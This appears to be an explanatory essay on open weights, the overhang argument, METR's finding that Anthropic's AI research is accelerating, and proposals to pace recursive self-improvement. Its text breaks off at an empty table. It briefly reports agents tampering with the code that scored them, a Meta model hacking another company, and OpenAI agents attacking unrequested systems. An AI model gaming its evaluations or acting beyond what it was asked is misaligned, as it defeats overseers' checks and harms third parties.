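- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

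Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

He agrees with much of the letter, including its points about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he disputes two of its safety claims. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories were more cautious than his summary suggests, as they wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

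Amodei illustrates the second disagreement with biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. But in cybersecurity, a defender can sometimes send out a patch within hours. Giving attackers and defenders the same model could therefore favor defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology.

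Zuckerberg, in an essay two weeks later, was less worried about biology. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and he would change course if harmful cases began to appear. His response leaves much of Amodei's scenario unaddressed. Controls on materials do little if the materials are already widely available, and by the time the first case appears, nobody can withdraw the weights.

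Amodei wants testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but they can't show how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which is the other half of his comparison. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms," so their position on such a model depends on whether a dangerous test result counts as a demonstrated harm.

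### Who would profit

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, criticized attempts to label Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition." He argued that such a label would also hurt American developers (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). The startups Thinking Machines and Cursor both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that developers can use without sending data to China.

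Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on these models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban supports this claim, though testing requirements and limits on distillation could also burden Anthropic's competitors.

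The letter's supporters also have commercial interests. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia can sell more chips if more organizations run their own models. Meta has no cloud-computing business, and analysts cited by Columbia Journalism Review said it therefore gained from open models that other companies could host.

These motives don't predict everyone's behavior. Google and OpenAI signed even though they were among the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out. Their initial absence had drawn a lot of attention, so they may have signed partly to end the criticism. Both sides stand to profit from their own proposals, so looking at motives does little to settle whether the proposals are right.

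### Does openness speed up AI?

Unlike the letter, which is mainly about weights, Bostrom's 2017 paper is mainly about publishing algorithms, ideas and source code. He argued that publishing should speed up the use of existing methods in the short run. Software and ideas are non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others), so making them free lets more people use them at little extra cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because AI researchers already published so much.

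Over a longer period, companies may invest less in research if rivals can freely copy the results. They would still have some reasons to invest, because whoever has an idea first can profit from it while others work out how to copy it, and because talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Openness also saves researchers from duplicating one another's work. Bostrom's best guess was that a lab speeds up AI by voluntarily publishing more of its basic research. He was unsure whether a rule or social norm that made every lab more open would also speed it up.

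Faster progress could have benefits even if it leaves less time for alignment. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today would gain a great deal if superintelligence arrived sooner and greatly reduced the death rate. Bostrom also thought a general increase in openness would put alignment at a disadvantage, because safety researchers would probably publish much of their work anyway and so would benefit less than capabilities researchers.

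But Bostrom thought a modest increase in openness would have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. He was more concerned about how openness would change the race between developers.

### Who can afford to pause

If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined that a method for controlling a superintelligent system might take six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system was ready. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind any rival that didn't stop to do the same, and might lose its influence over what happened next.

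A safety method might also make an AI system less useful, for instance by making it run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead of everyone else could accept this for a while, but one in a close race might not. As more groups come near the frontier, coordination gets harder and at least one group is more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards. These problems could all arise even if openness did not make advanced AI arrive any sooner, so they belong mostly to the harm from spread.

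Zuckerberg's description of the industry suggests that leads are already short. He wrote that companies copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable." He warned that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk to American leadership. But he also said that if American labs got more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks might lead to safer results. Bostrom likewise holds that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, although a developer with a large lead may still choose not to be cautious.

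The argument applies less directly to weights than to research, since weights alone do not show a rival how to train a better model. If the main obstacle is compute, published algorithms will also do less to help rivals catch up. Openness also gives developers less reason to put speed ahead of safety if they expect to share in the benefits even when a rival wins.

Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it would help society prepare but might intensify the race. He saw less danger in publishing code and algorithms while advanced AI was still far off, because that information would spread before the final stage anyway. A lab could publish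 early and become secretive when it mattered, but rivals who knew it might do so would have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits. Deciding when to switch to secrecy is more pressing now than in 2017, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research.

### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

As a compromise, some developers release open models but keep their best ones closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, two days before the more capable GPT-5, which it kept closed. An essay in AI Frontiers argues against making this the general rule because users would then depend on a few large companies for the best AI, which it calls "digital feudalism."

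The essay accepts that open models carry extra risks but argues that governments should permit them by default. Governments should restrict a model only if its risks are unacceptable, they have weighed proven risks against the benefits, and less burdensome measures, such as fixing software vulnerabilities or controlling the ingredients for weapons, would not work. They should consider confidence in the evidence as well as the probability and size of the harm. The essay cites experts' wide disagreement about loss of control as a reason not to restrict models on present evidence.

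The essay qualifies this default by allowing limits on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible purpose. It also calls for governments to monitor new risks and fund better tests. If necessary, governments could require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with public safety institutes and document their reasons for releasing a model. The essay also notes that frontier models cost so much to train that few companies may be willing to give them away.

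The essay's premise that even the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage is outdated, because models have become much more capable since August 2025. Zuckerberg himself now proposes giving the government early versions of frontier models during training, so that it can strengthen critical systems before release.

How much evidence should be required to justify restrictions is a more lasting problem. Waiting for strong evidence makes sense when people can correct a mistake, but developers can't recall released weights, and no one would be left to gather evidence after an extinction. People who agree with the essay can reply that almost any general-purpose technology might do terrible harm under some speculative scenario, so speculation alone can't justify restrictions. Outside evaluation before release, which resembles the mandatory testing that Amodei wants, would partly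 satisfy both sides. They would still have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept before an irreversible release.

### Where Meta stands now

Meta was once the most prominent company to argue for open frontier models. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He qualified this view in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), where he warned of "novel safety concerns" and said the company would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta also delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth.

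In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Three months later Meta signed the open-weights letter, and in an August essay Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

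The first new release was Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. The model's license limits commercial use, which would probably put it on the lowest level of the G7's openness scale.

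Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the company's most capable models. Meta offered access to them through its own API but has kept Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta has therefore adopted the compromise that AI Frontiers criticized.

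Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg can still argue that Muse Wonder fits his philosophy, because Meta sells access to it instead of keeping it for internal use. But Meta can change or withdraw the model at any time, so its users depend on a single provider, which Meta warned about when it signed the July letter.

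## The case for staying at the frontier and showing what models can do

Some people who take extinction risk seriously still think that advancing AI, or showing what it can do, can make the world safer. They usually make one of two arguments. According to the overhang argument, if developers draw out a model's abilities early, people get more warning and later jumps are smaller. According to the "race to the top" argument, a careful company at the frontier can push its competitors to be more careful too. The overhang argument could justify the work of an outside tester who never trains a model, while the race to the top argument applies only to a company that builds and sells strong models.

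### Drawing out abilities early

Paul Christiano had already used the overhang argument to defend RLHF. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), he applied it to language model agents such as AgentGPT, which carry out tasks step by step. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He wanted the group to publish its tests, its results and its observations about what agents did well and badly. He was even willing to publish small improvements in agent design where the group couldn't easily separate them from the results.

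In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a modest increase in spending on agents could suddenly make AI much more capable. Christiano called this neglected potential "dry tinder." Working on agents in 2023 would use up the easiest improvements, leaving fewer to make when investment rose.

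He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he had sympathy for estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth about twice as much for safety as a day in 2023. Researchers could by then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments would be paying more attention. If r is the time recovered later for each day lost now, and v is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then:

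net benefit, in present days = r × v − 1

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even although AI arrives half a day sooner. Across his own range for r, the result runs from a loss of one day at r = 0 to a gain of 0.8 of a day at r = 0.9. In the first section's formula, every lost month does the same harm, but Christiano's argument depends on some months mattering more than others.

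This argument cannot justify speeding up AI in general. Christiano noted that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings every milestone forward by a day. Only areas with little investment have much easy progress left to use up. Agents were arguably such an area in 2023, but they no longer are, now that OpenAI can set 10,000 of them to work on one mathematics problem. Even in 2023, Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. He thought faster progress in AI as a whole was harmful on balance, though less harmful than many people feared.

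### Agents that reason in readable steps

Christiano had another reason to worry less about agents. An early agent such as AutoGPT pursued a goal through steps that the language model wrote out in words, so people could read the plan, see what each step was for and intervene if something looked wrong. He contrasted this with a larger model that developers train as a single unit to succeed at the whole task by methods nobody can follow.

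He expected the agent to be the safer of two equally capable systems. Its ability comes partly from how its steps fit together, so it can use a weaker model, which he thought was less likely to learn to deceive its developers. The agent also chooses steps that a person would approve of instead of whatever raises a measurable score, which makes reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) less likely. Better agents might therefore let people use less dangerous models for useful work, such as helping with alignment research.

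One reader concluded from this that researchers should keep quiet about how to train base models but can share test results and ways of getting more out of existing models.

Christiano's argument has held up only in part. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks that involve reasoning and tools, so more of an agent's skill comes from the model itself and less from the readable steps built around it. Christiano said the argument hardly applied to systems trained end to end. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but by 2025 evaluators had caught agents tampering with the code that scored them. Readable steps still help people supervise agents, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they were for AutoGPT.

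### What sharing information adds

Christiano expected most of the benefit to come from better understanding, whatever form AI took. A company that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous abilities when they know about them. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

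He gave several reasons for expecting little harm. The people pushing AI forward hardest were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so getting more people excited would add less and less. They also already knew what their models could do, whereas politicians and other outsiders did not. And he thought recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and more efficient training, which did not depend much on knowing in detail what models do well or badly.

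Nobody has measured these effects, and Christiano was not a neutral judge, since he had encouraged ARC Evals to do this work. His reasoning is strongest for publishing test results, because an evaluator can tell the public what an existing model does without making a better one. A company that trains a stronger model to demonstrate it has also advanced the frontier. A product launch may also attract far more investors than a technical report.

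### Would the overhang have closed anyway?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, had objected to the overhang argument five months earlier in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Replying to Christiano's defense of RLHF, it argued that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. It said that no theory predicts which abilities are safe to draw out of which model, so each attempt is risky, and the risk grows as models improve. Conjecture also pointed out that people can gain money and prestige by finding reasons to advance AI. It therefore wanted an overwhelming case before anyone advanced AI in the name of safety.

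Part of its argument was that small early gains compound. Critics in the online discussion answered that under exponential growth, the effect on dates doesn't compound. If capability doubles every year, a method that raises it by 10% brings each later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days, whether researchers find the method now or in five years. The milestones stay 50 days early even as the gap in capability widens. Dates move further only if the early gain also speeds up later growth, for example by attracting extra investment.

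Another participant then gave three conditions under which closing an overhang early would be obviously good: someone would almost certainly close it eventually, closing it early would not lead people to invest more or give researchers new insights, and the overhang is not the only thing preventing AGI. Others objected that many worthwhile actions have some bad effects, and the participant retreated to the claim that the benefits are usually much smaller than the costs. The conditions are still a good way to identify those costs.

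The condition that someone would have closed the overhang anyway is most likely to hold for software ideas that take few resources to develop. Both sides cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said the idea stayed for years within a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, which slowed progress until labs learned of it and trained models to use it. Christiano replied that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it earlier. He thought it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. If he is right, keeping it secret would have delayed progress very little.

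Larger choices, such as which kind of AI to build, are harder to call inevitable. Conjecture thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had steered the whole field toward very large language models, and that AI might otherwise have developed quite differently. On that view, a lab that demonstrates a new direction may create new potential for progress that others can exploit, as well as using up existing potential.

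History gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considered a five-year ban on AI progress during which computer chips kept improving, so that developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended and society would have less time to adapt to each new level of ability. It found no examples of similar catch-up growth in other technologies. Land speed records came closest, but the discussion of that essay describes the effect as partial and short-lived. This evidence bears only indirectly on Christiano's case, where the potential for catch-up growth comes from low spending instead of a ban. But a researcher at AI Impacts reported preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance had no visible effect on the later rate of progress. If that holds for AI, slower progress later would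 make up for little of the time lost to an early advance.

### Money, insights and the last barrier

Christiano conceded that better agents would bring more investment. He argued that the extra money would run into shortages of chips and people, which would limit the harm but not remove it. So the condition about investment fails, and the remaining dispute is over how much harm the extra investment would do.

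Christiano's argument about insights relied on his view that detailed knowledge of what models could do had not driven much recent progress. That view was more plausible when people did nearly all AI research themselves. An agent that can help with research produces insights of its own, so making it work a year earlier also gives developers an extra year of its help. Christiano anticipated this, noting that AI doing much of the research would make later time more valuable but also harder to recover, and he expected the two effects to cancel out.

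The sharpest disagreement is about an overhang that is the last barrier to AGI. Conjecture's defender thought that closing such an overhang faster would obviously be bad. Christiano thought that if GPT-4 could already transform the world with the right agent design, the case for finding out would be stronger, because people could stop building larger models and get what they needed from the relatively safe ones they had.

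His answer works only if developers would stop. He also treats noticing an overhang and closing it as nearly the same thing. A tester who shows that existing models can do much more than they do now may persuade people to slow down, but publishing the design that makes this possible leaves them little time to do so.

### How a race to the top would work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a case for Anthropic that doesn't require an overhang. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that a company making good choices can change what the rest of the industry does. Several companies can already build powerful AI, so he thinks how they do it matters enormously.

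Amodei says good practices spread in three main ways. Anthropic publishes technical safety methods, which other companies can adopt. It also publishes analyses of risk, which help the public and governments oversee the industry. And its practices attract employees and sometimes customers, whom competitors don't want to lose. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

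He rejects a common reading of the phrase, that Anthropic should build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he accepts that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Amodei's evidence is his experience of hiring. He gives no figures on how many practices other companies adopted, or would have adopted anyway. Competitors who become interested in a practice may still not adopt it, especially if it is expensive. Publishing a risk report costs far less than delaying a profitable model. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers with employee-like access to a company, are a promising recent example. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's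 chief executive, said he supported the idea. The White House then promoted similar steps across the industry. But public alarm about AI was growing at the same time, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic's example contributed.

Amodei also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A company slightly behind the frontier might therefore keep much of the influence while speeding up the field less. To justify being first, Anthropic would have to show that the additional influence outweighs the additional acceleration, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

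One participant in the 2023 discussion of Conjecture's essay thought Anthropic's expected effect was good, partly because it sped up AI significantly less than the alternative developers did. They still felt "significant unease" about the plan and would not have joined it. Anthropic was much smaller then, and its models are now among the strongest in the world.

### The pace at Anthropic

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The finding came from METR, an independent nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR took no payment for the work.

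METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

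The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated what the doubling would require. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. She used a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. In a simple model where research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She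 raised her guess to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. These figures depend on her assumptions, but they suggest that an agent drawn out early now adds a great deal to later research, which is the kind of effect that makes closing an overhang harmful.

The finding is awkward for Amodei, who had called on September 12 for AI companies to slow down. It shows that the downside he conceded may be growing quickly, at a company whose strategy depends on the benefits being larger. But almost all of the year METR studied came before his call, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored his advice. He also wants governments and companies to govern the pace of AI together, and he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. METR didn't measure how much Anthropic speeds up anyone else.

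Nobody has a comparable measurement of those benefits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's reply and what stays hidden

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but a British House of Commons committee later asked it about the report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote, "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions," and called the findings serious. She refused to give the committee the full text.

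Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it withheld confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Soares and Leake give much the same reason for secrecy. Withholding the information also protects Anthropic's lead, and White acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He said that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would let Parliament check the evidence without giving it to competitors, so his request tests how far the company's concern is really about spreading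 dangerous knowledge.

The redactions also weaken one part of the race to the top, because the public can't use risk analysis it can't see. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how fast the company's work was accelerating. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

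Staying at the frontier doesn't by itself let society see what is coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Even well-informed people had missed it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Their surprise supports Christiano's point that information about capabilities is valuable, and outside evaluators supplied that information without releasing a model or publishing a training method.

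Holding back a product can widen the gap between an AI company's internal work and what the public sees of it. In a written question to the British government on November 30, 2026, the MP David Reed referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Such a pause keeps the model away from people who might misuse it. But unless the company also stops using the model for its own research, that research can keep accelerating while the public sees less of it.

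## The view that compute and automated AI research matter more

Research at Anthropic has sped up even though the company keeps its strongest models private and withholds details that could help competitors. Some people take this as evidence that publications, public demonstrations and open weights are no longer the main reasons AI advances so fast. They point instead to computing power and to AI systems that do AI research, both of which a company can expand in private. Few of them say outright that the three activities have stopped mattering, and their view is mostly implied by what they want to control. In July 2026, for example, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI research but did not mention publication or open weights.

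### How the loop works

AI can speed up its own development in five steps:

1. A company trains a model, and its researchers start using it, often before customers can.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and finds bugs, so the researchers test more ideas each week.
3. Some of the ideas turn out to be better algorithms. Anthropic has called these "compute multipliers," because they make the same computing power go further.
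4. The company uses them in its next training run, usually with more chips as well, and gets a more capable model.
5. The researchers switch to the new model, and the cycle starts again.

Cotra measures capability by multiplying the compute multipliers by the training compute. When two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let a be the old growth rate of the multipliers and c the growth rate of training compute. If c stays the same and overall progress doubles, the multipliers must grow k times as fast as before:

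k × a + c = 2 × (a + c), so k = 2 + c/a

If compute grew half as fast as the multipliers in the past, k is 2.5, and if the two grew equally fast, k is 3. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3. She starts from this step to guess that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research labor about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. She means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, not that each has become a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

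The loop could keep accelerating or level off. Better models do more of the work, but each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation extends a trend only about a year old and assumes no new shortage appears.

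### Chips as a supply of researchers

Growth in computing power partly explains why AI progresses quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

If agents can do research, buying chips also gives a company more researchers. The company then has to divide its chips between running those agents, testing their ideas and training the next model. Mowshowitz quotes a loose estimate by Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI, that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. The companies can therefore get much more out of the same models.

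Compute growth and automated AI research are not completely private. Even a company that publishes nothing needs customers or investors to pay for its chips, and they want to see what its models can do.

### Signs that the loop has started

METR tracks progress partly by AI models' "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

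An earlier version of METR's chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the trend for public models has become only slightly steeper. The trend shows that models are getting better at the kind of work AI researchers do, but it is weak evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development, because people could also produce a steady exponential trend without AI's help.

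METR also tested judgment by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models in coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but they can't easily do this for choosing a research direction. The need for human judgment may therefore limit how far the loop goes. But Anthropic's research sped up anyway, so the loop can apparently start without AI that has good judgment, even if it can't yet run without people.

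The figures from inside companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity instead of quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modeled what the figure implies for research, and a reader of his analysis worked through an extreme case. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase means that the other work has become faster too, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

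### Google's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

Several weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress and faster releases, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own and said people would keep overseeing it.

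Both accounts could be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which can save a lot of time on some jobs while others still slow the whole process. But he gave no measurements, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The accounts may also differ because of their audiences, since a company has reason to report low risk in a safety document and fast progress in an interview with the *Financial Times*. The October report usefully distinguishes speeding up parts of the work from speeding up all of it, but it is Google's assessment of itself.

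In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the think tank researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this automation would speed up progress in AI capabilities. This seems a fair summary of the evidence outside Anthropic.

### What AI company employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement published on July 28, 2026, warned that if companies automate AI research, capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control them. Industry, governments and society might then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules to control the pace of automated AI research.

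They wanted the ability to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They also set no speed limit or conditions for imposing one. A person could therefore sign while believing that full speed was the right pace for now. Being able to slow down later would probably require some way for rival companies and countries to check how much automated research the others were doing.

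A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The last of these, John Schulman, added that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

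Skeptics suspect that such warnings are good for business. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. Scientific American noted that this came days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train." Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the July statement, because its signatories work for competing companies and almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day gave no name.

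### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack.

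He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

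Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn so little about alignment from the models of that time. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano also expected extra time to be worth more later than earlier. Soares would disagree about the value of the models, since he thinks alignment is held back by a lack of slow conceptual work, which researchers could have been doing all along.

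In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. It would let the government block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A law that covered only releases would not stop companies from using unreleased models to automate AI research.

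Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants the limit to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people intervening or understanding what it does. He doesn't object to AI that only filters data or makes chips run more efficiently.

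Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company can still use the model for safety research during those two weeks, which gives safety work a small head start.

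Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow its capabilities work for longer than the delay does.

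### How much time these measures would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delays using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
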